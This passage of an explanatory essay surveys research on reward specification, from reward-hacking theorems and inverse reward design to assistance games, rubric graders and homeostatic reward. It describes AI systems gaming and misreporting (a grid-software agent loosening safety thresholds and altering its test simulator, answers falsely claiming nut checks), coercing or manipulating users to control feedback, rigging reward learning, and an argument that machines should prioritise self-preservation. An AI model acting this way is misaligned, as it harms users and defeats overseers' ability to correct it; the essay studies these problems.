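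The proof works in a similar way. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Randomized policies fill in the space between deterministic ones, so if two reward functions disagree about the size of a difference between policies, they also disagree about the order of some policies. Skalse and colleagues also found that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because even these smaller sets contain a continuous region of policies with room to vary in every direction.

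The result changes if the robot has only a finite number of policies. If it must choose one of the three dinners and can't randomize, a proxy of 10, 10 and 0 is unhackable and still useful, since it rules out toast. Skalse and colleagues claimed that a proxy like this exists for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) not all lie on one line. With only stew and toast to choose from, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it, so no such proxy simplifies the true ranking.

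The definition of hackable is very strict. A tiny disagreement counts, and so does one that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would earn it nothing on a dishwashing reward and a great deal on the true one. That makes the pair hackable, but nobody needs to worry about it. They say themselves that a hackable pair may never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, and designers need other evidence to judge how likely or how serious the harm would be. (There are many recorded cases, such as a program that circled for points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing.)

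*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict. It shows that, under certain conditions, the reward the designers are using is unhackable on a pair of policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. The guarantee covers only this pair, but a company deciding whether to replace an old system with a new one may care most about that comparison.

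Skalse and colleagues are more pessimistic about bounded tasks. If the reward for a narrow task stands in for everything people value, the pair is hackable, so the narrow reward can't by itself keep behaviour within broad human values. They recommend limiting which policies the machine can use or how hard it optimizes. This fits the kitchen example, where the minimum set for flavour, rather than the wording of the proxy, protected the household.

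### How much the designers would have to write

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a safe objective needs. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and assume that designers fix the reward before the machine learns about its environment.

Their starting point is that incompetence is fairly safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over and stay there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between those two levels. They then prove a lower bound on the number of bits about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain if the machine is to stay above the threshold:

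bits ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable machine's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. D measures the distance between safe performance and the performance of a machine with an arbitrary reward, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula divides by p because a safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the designers need a long list of alternatives.

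Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could fix either problem once they knew about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

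Those figures depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. On the paper's scale, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline for an arbitrary reward is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The bound reaches terabytes or more only if safe outcomes are so rare that singling out even one takes a huge amount of information.

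The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since a diner who rejects one burnt stew will reject most burnt stews. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value, and they argue that the requirement could remain enormous. But the groups are still independent of each other, so a machine can't learn a general rule such as "people dislike being poisoned" and apply it across groups. The theorem is therefore much weaker evidence about human values than it is about values as unrelated as it assumes, for which the evidence is strong.

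Their paper also supports the reply that designers can limit optimization. They prove that even with very little information about what people want, some proxy with a moderate amount of optimization does better than acting blindly, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In the slow but delicious kitchen, the household gains as long as the robot stops near the even split, and at 5, 5, 5 and 1 it is still better off than it was with the old cook. Knowing when to stop is hard, because the proxy keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. Stopping early also gives up some of what a more capable machine could have achieved.

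### Why contracts have gaps

These results all concern what happens after designers have left something out or got something slightly wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why designers should expect this to happen, by comparing a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and they have recognized for decades that people can almost never write one.

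Even a simple deal has gaps. In their example, one person promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and another promises to pay $200. The agreement doesn't excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten.

Contracts can have gaps because nobody thought of a situation, because planning for every situation would take more effort than it is worth, or because a court couldn't check whether a condition had been met. People also leave some gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, engineering time is expensive, and they don't know how to turn some goals into a reward that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

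The comparison also suggests that measuring more can make things worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is hard to test. Economists have shown that weakening the reward for the measurable task, or paying a fixed salary, can be better. Designers of a self-driving car might likewise make the reward for speed smaller, so that it doesn't outweigh an unreliable measure of courtesy to other drivers. The analogy is imperfect, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about the children, whereas a robot with a flat reward has no reason to cook at all.

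Another idea is to "sell the firm" to the worker, who then keeps the profits and so has a reason to care about everything that affects profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs could be rewarded both for correct tags and for wider business results, such as the size of the network, recruitment and bad publicity. This would account for some effects that a score based only on correct tags leaves out. But a company's results are still a proxy, and they leave out harms that don't affect its accounts.

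### What fills the gaps for people

Human contracts work reasonably well despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only moving boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase.

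A worker knows that the written terms of a contract aren't the whole agreement. Law and custom add implied terms, including one against smashing the employer's property. A worker who ignores them might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel guilty. The employer relies on these terms and penalties without having to write them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an aligned machine will need a similar way to consult the norms around it. They don't think designers can simply program the norms in, because that would be as hard as writing a complete contract.

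A simpler solution might be to penalize the robot for side effects, meaning changes to anything outside its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a perfect version works in their model. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute unchanged, a higher proxy always means higher true value. In the kitchen with the old cook, this would protect the delicious food, but it would also stop the robot from moving any effort out of flavour, so the household would never get the even split it prefers. The robot would also need to know which attributes to hold constant, which is difficult when the designers can't list them.

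Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the right amount of impact depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients, in which case they may care very much. A fixed penalty is the same in both cases, but someone who understands the people involved can usually tell them apart. Designers could also keep revising the proxy as they see its effects, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can help if the robot changes things slowly enough. Another option is inverse reward design, in which the machine treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers meant.

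### Whether human text supplies the missing terms

Language models have changed this part of the argument. Their training text includes many examples of broken vases, food allergies and sacred objects, and they can usually explain what a reasonable worker would do about them. Defenders of current methods can therefore argue that designers no longer have to write down the implied terms, because people have already done so in books, court judgments and customer complaints.

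Learning from human text is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can convey so much information. The bound in Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to all the information the proxy contains about people's preferences, whatever its source, and human text contains a lot of it. Learning from text also weakens their assumption that each value is separate, since a model can apply what it has learned about one case of poisoning to another.

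But text most clearly provides only one of the two abilities that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask for, which is predicting what a community would condemn. A machine must also count that condemnation against an action when it chooses what to do. A language model that imitates people may do both to some extent, because people usually avoid what their community condemns. If designers then train it to maximize a separate score, the score may reward something else. The kitchen robot could correctly answer every question about nut allergies and still learn to use peanut oil if training rewards only cheaper dinners.

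Marklund and colleagues discuss the common precaution of penalizing the model during this later training for moving too far from its original behaviour. They treat the penalty as a way of limiting optimization, which likewise makes the model less capable. Their theorem doesn't cover rewards for imitating human actions, but they think the great promise of superintelligence lies in doing what people don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could still reward a machine for curing it, but the machine would have no human example to imitate.

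## The view that the reward should stay open to correction

If designers are bound to forget something, they could treat the reward function as a first draft and fill in the rest using evidence about what people want. Researchers have proposed several versions of this idea, which differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. It might come from the draft itself, a person's behavior, people's ratings, or measurements that a user can approve or reject.

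### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer called Alice who builds a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting to the gold quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward doesn't reliably penalize lava, so the robot may drive into it.

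They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and take into account where she expected to use it. She chose that reward because it led to good behaviour on grass and dirt. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on both. So the robot can learn a lot about grass from her choice but nothing about lava.

To put this into practice, the robot starts with a set of candidate true rewards and a probability for each. It then works out how likely a designer with each set of wishes would have been to write the reward that Alice wrote:

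P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of what a robot following the written reward would do in the design environment, the places the designer had in mind. β measures how good designers are at choosing rewards. If β is 0, they pick at random, and if it is very high, they nearly always pick the best reward available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate is the true reward, given the written one.

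Suppose the kitchen robot's designers had in mind a kitchen without peanuts, where the robot could only brown onions or burn them. They could reward either, and they rewarded browning. The robot considers four candidates for the true reward function, all equally likely at first. In three of them, browned onions are worth 1 and burnt onions 0, but peanuts are worth 0 in the first, −100 in the second and +100 in the third. In the fourth, the household likes its onions burnt and doesn't care about peanuts.

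With β at 3, a designer with any of the first three sets of wishes would reward browning with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95 percent. A designer who wanted burnt onions would reward browning about 5 percent of the time. The robot therefore assigns a probability of nearly 33 percent to each of the first three candidates and less than 2 percent to the fourth. It has learned that people want browned onions, but not whether they want peanuts.

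The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. As before, buying peanut oil instead of sunflower oil saves 0.005 points. Leaving aside the unlikely fourth candidate, dinner averages 1.005 with peanut oil and 1 with sunflower oil, because the +100 and the −100 cancel. A robot that maximized the average would buy the peanut oil. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with a single reward, so computing the uncertainty would be wasted effort. Their robot instead samples some candidates and chooses the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −98.995 for peanut oil and 1 for sunflower oil, so it buys sunflower oil.

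A candidate reward function that gives every plan a low score will always look like the worst case, even if it ranks the plans in the same order as the others. The robot therefore has to compare each score with a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results using typical behaviour in the design environment. They suspect this was because their test maps closely resembled the design map, and that other situations may need a different reference point.

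### What the robot did about lava

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The design map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often went into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design largely avoided it.

In the easiest version, the robot had a lava detector, but Alice had never needed to decide how much its reading should count. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

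In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 noisy numbers for each square, and Alice fitted her reward to samples of grass, dirt and target. The method still worked well when the reward used those raw numbers, but it did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target and the reward used only the labels. The method then had to find a reward over the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

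The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the household loves peanuts, the kitchen robot has passed up a dinner worth 101. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and add that the method won't work unless some candidate comes close to the true reward. They also assume that the designer's mistakes are fairly simple. A designer who always underestimates the same thing would mislead the robot every time.

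They expected that asking the designer questions would be the key to using the method well. This seems right, since a household could settle the peanut question in one sentence. Later work kept the same basic inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for the true reward don't have to be rewards the designer could have written, so people's wishes can be more complicated than any formula available to the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the original method's caution as a preference for actions whose reward the likely candidates agree on.

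### Learning from people as they act

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an older approach that doesn't need a written draft of the reward. It is a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players share the human's reward function, but at the start only the human knows it. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the human a reason to teach it.

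Researchers have proved that a human working with a robot shouldn't simply act as if the robot weren't there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cooking example in which the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here it helps because picking up an ingredient would make the robot more likely to guess the wrong recipe.

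For years, researchers could solve these games only when there were very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

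A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it lost no points by doing nothing. AssistanceZero did better by learning to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then planning with those predictions. It built about 27 percent of the house when paired with a simulated person, whose own actions fell from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, the person broke one block, and it removed the other extra blocks.

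This is good evidence that a machine can respond to correction without anyone rewriting its reward. But the designers had already decided that a good house was one that matched the blueprint block for block, and the only open question was which blueprint. There is no such blueprint for a good dinner or a good life. The method also needs a model of how people behave, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded games by five people.

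They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the standard algorithm slightly more active. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Ratings, constitutions and rubrics

Companies that make chatbots mostly took another route, training reward models on people's comparisons of answers. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

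P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. An answer that scores 2 should beat an answer that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues see two main drawbacks. Answers can fool the raters, so training may reward deception. And because raters usually judge one reply at a time, the chatbot has little reason to ask what the user meant. A reward model also isn't uncertain in the way Alice's robot is. It gives a single number for an answer about peanuts even if nobody rated one.

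Developers have since added written instructions. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Often, a grading model scores an answer against a document like these, or against a shorter list of criteria called a rubric, and that score serves as the reward.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dinner menu within a budget and mentions that one guest has a nut allergy. A rubric might give 5 points for dealing with the allergy, 3 for cooking times and 2 for staying within budget, and subtract 8 for any dish that normally contains nuts. If the chatbot suggests a cheap pesto pasta and gives cooking times, it scores 3 + 2 − 8 = −3. If it checks every dish for nuts and gives cooking times but goes over budget, it scores 5 + 3 = 8.

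A general document can cover cases that no rubric lists. If it includes a rule against endangering people, a competent grader can apply that rule to nuts, shellfish or undercooked chicken. The grader can fill some gaps in the document, as a court does with an incomplete contract. This is a big improvement on a formula with four terms. It also makes correction easier, since the developers can edit a sentence where they once had to collect thousands of new ratings.

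But the reward is the number the grader produces, which may differ from the number its designers would have given. The grader can read the menu but can't taste the food. If it gives 5 points to any answer that says the food was checked for nuts, training will reward that claim whether or not it is true.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this problem in future training. A language model would play the user, and a separate judge would see a full description of the task that is hidden from the assistant. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge. For programming, designers could hide some of the tests from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user had missed. The method would protect against a gullible user only to the extent that the judge is harder to fool. Laidlaw and colleagues haven't tried it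 on language models.

Steven Byrnes doubts that written principles will carry over to the more powerful systems he expects. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that old failures will return because programmers write the reward functions for reinforcement learning in code, not in natural language. Grading models complicate this claim, since the code can now give a model an English document and use the model's score as the reward. The claim holds up better if it means that the reward function captures only one model's reading of the document, not the document's meaning. Training then selects for answers that the model scores highly.

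### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton point out that their grounded rewards can draw on many measurements, including cost, hunger, exam results, profit and energy consumption. They agree that maximizing any one of these wouldn't give people a general-purpose assistant they could steer.

So they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine several health measurements, and for one who wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user can also say how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts the network. The system optimizes the user's feedback at the upper level and the network's current mixture of measurements at the lower level.

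In Silver's health example from the 2025 podcast, the system might base its reward on resting heart rate at first, then include anxiety once the user says that it matters too.

Suppose a system's reward is 1 point for each beat per minute taken off the user's resting heart rate. A harsh exercise plan lowers the rate by 10 beats but raises the user's anxiety by 4 points on a ten-point scale. A gentler plan lowers it by 6 beats and doesn't change the user's anxiety. The harsh plan scores higher, 10 to 6. After the user complains, the system subtracts 3 from the reward for each extra point of anxiety. The harsh plan now scores 10 − 12 = −2, while the gentler plan still scores 6.

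The user never had to work out that a point of anxiety was worth three heartbeats, and might not have thought of anxiety at all before trying the harsh plan. This is one answer to the complaint that people can't list what they care about in advance. Silver and Sutton also argue that a little feedback could direct a lot of learning, because the system can practise on the measurements without asking the user about every step.

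### What the system gains by controlling the feedback

In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes describes how a very capable system could exploit such a reward. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase sleep, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. If the reward is a Spanish exam result, it could bribe whoever runs the exam.

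Silver would say that the user's feedback prevents this. He has argued that a system that started covering the world in paperclips would notice people's distress and switch to optimizing something else. Byrnes replies that the system could also raise its score by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they show fewer signs of distress.

The paint shaker is the weaker example because a user whose fitness isn't improving will eventually complain, and the system will stop relying on the tracker, as Silver and Sutton intend. Forced feedback is more serious because it removes the complaints that were supposed to correct the system's other mistakes.

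The exercise example shows why a system might interfere even if its reward doesn't mention feedback. If it judges the future by its current reward, a complaint will lower its total by 4 points, because it will have to switch from a plan worth 10 to a plan worth 6. It therefore gains by keeping the user quiet. Designers could instead reward it for the user's satisfaction, which would give it a reason to listen, but also a reason to make the user report satisfaction by any means available.

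Byrnes considers the two-level design separately, though he says he isn't sure he has understood it. He pictures a small learning system inside the reward function that chooses weights for, say, 100 measurements, based on whether the user presses a "good" or "bad" button. If every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, he argues, no way of choosing among them can help.

The conclusion follows if every option is dangerous, but Byrnes doesn't prove that. He gives examples and challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game. His case is strong for a system that can threaten people, but weak for an app that can only send a weekly exercise plan. However, Silver and Sutton propose systems that act autonomously in the real world and pursue goals over years, so it's fair to judge their reward function by what such a system could do.

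Byrnes also considers some possible fixes. People could unplug a system that misbehaved, but they would have to stay ahead of an increasingly capable opponent. They could reward the system only for the next hour, but it would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He still thinks a good reward function probably exists, but complains that nobody has found it.

His objection applies much less to today's chatbots. He thinks that when a chatbot trained on human ratings acts kindly, people can be reasonably confident that it isn't hiding callous indifference, because it gets most of its tendencies from human text. A system that learns mainly from its own experience wouldn't have that advantage.

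### How a learner can steer what it learns

Byrnes's examples involve threats and bribes, but a machine can steer its reward by much milder means, such as choosing whom to ask. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study machines that learn their reward and pursue it at the same time. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts whichever goal the parent names. A child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor can expect only 1.

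Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child will ask the mother. The child has then chosen the goal and learned nothing, even though nobody has lied or made a threat. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the learner's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers.

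A learner may even accept a loss to rig the result. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking her wastes a point whichever career the child is headed for, since a banker would get 9 instead of 10 and a doctor 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that this kind of waste can't happen in an unriggable process, and that any riggable process will produce it under some relabelling of the rewards.

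An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether the machine plays white or black, and the machine then gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it gets a point when the other side wins. The process still counts as unriggable, because white and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded. The machine will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

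They therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either one only reveals what both think.

An experiment tested these ideas on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's opinion counted as the correct one, and the experiment compared an ordinary learner with one that couldn't influence its reward.

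| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's standard | Reward of the learner that can't influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

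In the first case, the learner already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to ask her anyway, because only her actual answer changes its reward. In the second, more worrying case, the learner knows that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it doesn't ask, its reward remains an even mixture of the two careers, so the money counts for 5, but if it asked, the money would count for nothing. A kitchen robot with the same flaw would avoid asking about allergies, because the answer could only rule out cheap recipes.

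Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their solution with an envelope. If the machine's task is to maximize the reward that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. If its task is to maximize the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the machine on, writing the note gains it nothing, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written. The learner in the last column of the table uses this solution, pursuing whatever goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

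The solution works on a grid, where everyone knows what would have happened without the robot. In a real home, the robot would have to estimate what the household would have said without it. That could be hard if, after ten years, the robot has introduced half the foods the household likes to eat.

### Whether the rule for updating is itself a reward

Any machine that learns its reward needs a rule for turning evidence into a reward. Somebody has to decide whose feedback counts, how much one complaint should change the weights, and what happens when two diners disagree. Is this rule just another top-level reward that designers have to get right in advance?

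In the setting that Armstrong and colleagues study, it is. They define a history as everything the machine does and observes from start to finish. For any history h, the learning process gives each candidate reward R a probability, and the machine maximizes the average:

Reward(h) = sum over all R of P(R | h) × R(h)

This is an ordinary reward function that depends on the whole history, and the designers fixed it when they chose the candidates and the rule for P. The child who would adopt either parent's goal seems open-minded, but has a complete reward function before asking either of them. It gives 10 for asking the mother, hearing "banker" and becoming one, and 1 for asking the father, hearing "doctor" and becoming one.

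Silver and Sutton come close to accepting this when they write in a footnote that one may view the user's feedback as the system's single overall reward and the measurements as a means of pursuing it. Similarly, Alice's robot is uncertain about lava, but not about its list of candidates, the value of β or the instruction to plan for the worst case.

So a reward that stays open to correction still has to be complete in one sense, but it is easier to write than a complete list of human values. The rule "Ask the household, and believe what it says" is much shorter than an account of everything a household might say, and it can deal with a guest the designers never imagined. But an error in the rule affects everything the machine learns through it. If the designers forget to mention nuts, the robot will spoil some dinners, whereas a rule that lets it choose whom to ask could make it misjudge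 every ingredient.

Designers can also keep the updating outside the machine. If people edit a constitution between training runs, and each run rewards the model only for its answers to separate questions, the reward doesn't depend on the next edit, so the model can't increase its reward within a run by influencing the editors. This protection gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a system is rewarded for a user's health over five years, people will probably edit its constitution several times in that period, and each edit may change how much reward the system can expect.

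Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but it "requires that much be sorted out rigorously in advance". Even the rule "ask a parent" needs definitions of "parent" and "asking" that the machine can't twist to its advantage.

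## The view that reward should rest on the needs of a body

Alice's robot and the fitness assistant both take their goals from people. Some researchers would instead start with the machine's own need to stay in working order. Man and Damasio (2019) observe in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that engineers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and leave open the question "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do.

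### A machine with something to lose

Living things survive through homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions in the body, such as temperature, within the limits life requires. Man and Damasio think that feelings, in creatures that have them, express how well this process is going and help to regulate behaviour. They ask whether a machine with a similar process could care about what it does. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect soft robotics to supply the raw materials for such machines, which would have to monitor their own internal state to notice threats to it.

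The body also has to be vulnerable. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability as a loop in which the body's condition affects the agent's ability to maintain that condition. If the kitchen robot's wheels slow down as its battery drains, the charger gets harder to reach the longer the robot waits.

Man and Damasio cite *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who made a more general argument. He argued that a living thing always has something at stake because, unlike a stone, it must keep replacing its own material to go on existing. Jonas thought that purpose comes from this need, and that a machine that only steers towards a target has no purpose of its own.

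On this view, a reward that isn't based on a body's needs is arbitrary. In the kitchen robot's formula, a point of flavour is worth twenty minutes only because a designer chose the weights 2 and 0.1. The charge below which a battery fails doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights. Man and Damasio also expect machines with needs to work better across a range of environments, where a fixed list of instructions might fail.

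Jonas's argument is about what it takes for a machine to have purposes of its own, but designers need to give it purposes that suit other people. A household robot could meet its own needs by keeping its battery charged and its motors cool, and still serve nuts to a dinner guest who is allergic to them.

### Reward as the relief of a need

The standard mathematical version comes from Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They point out that theories of learning tend to be circular, since animals are said to seek reward, and reward is defined as whatever they seek. They avoid this by defining reward through the state of the body, which scientists can measure.

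Each need has a current level, hᵢ, and an ideal level or set point, h*ᵢ. The drive, D, is the overall distance between them:

D = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises as a need gets worse, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because that fits how animals behave.

Suppose an animal needs only food, and let n = 4 and m = 2. The formula raises the food deficit to the fourth power and takes the square root, so the drive is the deficit squared.

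| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after one unit of food | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same amount of food earns five times as much reward for an animal with a deficit of 3 as for one with a deficit of 1. A full animal loses a point by eating more, because it overshoots the set point, so it stops eating without a separate rule. If each unit of food always earned 5 points, an animal that maximized its reward would never have a reason to stop.

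One need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal has a food deficit of 1 and isn't thirsty, a unit of food gives a reward of 1. If it also has a water deficit of 3, the same food lowers the drive only from √82 to √81, a reward of about 0.06. The formula makes the animal avoid risk, too. With a food deficit of 3, one unit for certain gives a reward of 5, while an even chance of two units or none gives an average reward of 4.

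Rewarding an animal for reducing its deficit favors prompt relief only if later rewards are discounted. Suppose an animal starts with a deficit of 3, has three steps, and is rewarded at each step by the drop in its squared deficit. It could eat its fill at once, wait until the last step, or let the deficit grow to 4 at the first step and eat its fill at the last. Without discounting, all three plans earn a total of 9, because later relief makes up for any earlier growth in the deficit. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, they earn 9, 7.29 and 5.96. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

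Keramati and Gutkin's theory can explain why animals sometimes act before they need anything, which older drive theories struggled to do. In one experiment, animals got a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned a similar response, because warming up in advance reduces the total deviation from normal temperature.

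Designers still have to choose the reward under this view. The formula is an ordinary reward function that has the condition of a body among its inputs, and someone has to pick the needs, the set points and the exponents. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that researchers who used reinforcement learning for homeostasis had to design a suitable reward signal first. Yoshida and Man reply that the settings aren't arbitrary, because they determine whether the agent can survive and function. That is convincing for the charge at which a battery fails, but less so for how heavily to weigh a half-empty battery against an overheated motor.

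### The brain's own reward function

Supporters of this view can point to the brain, where hunger and pain seem to train everything else. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small innate part centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, supports this division with evidence from maps of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem are among the regions with the greatest variety of neuron types. Chen and Macosko suggest that a learning system can grow by repeating the same parts, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuitry.

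They compare the innate part to AlphaZero's reward for winning. The comparison is plausible because researchers can produce particular drives by stimulating particular cells. In rodents, such experiments have produced thirst, itch, nausea and a hunger for air.

There is also evidence that bodily needs change the brain's response to reward. Keramati and Gutkin describe how ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. Many neuroscientists think these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.

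Neuroscientists disagree about much of the rest. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes reports that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains innate modules. It is also unclear how a fixed set of instincts can respond to ideas a person learns later. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, even though his brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict the innate system's reactions, which connects those reactions to learned concepts. According to the essay, the details of his theory are far from validated.

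Some researchers dispute even the set point. They think that a body has no target weight, for example, and that its weight settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a drive function can describe such a system if its set point is the level where the system settles. The mathematics then still works, but that level may not be good for the body.

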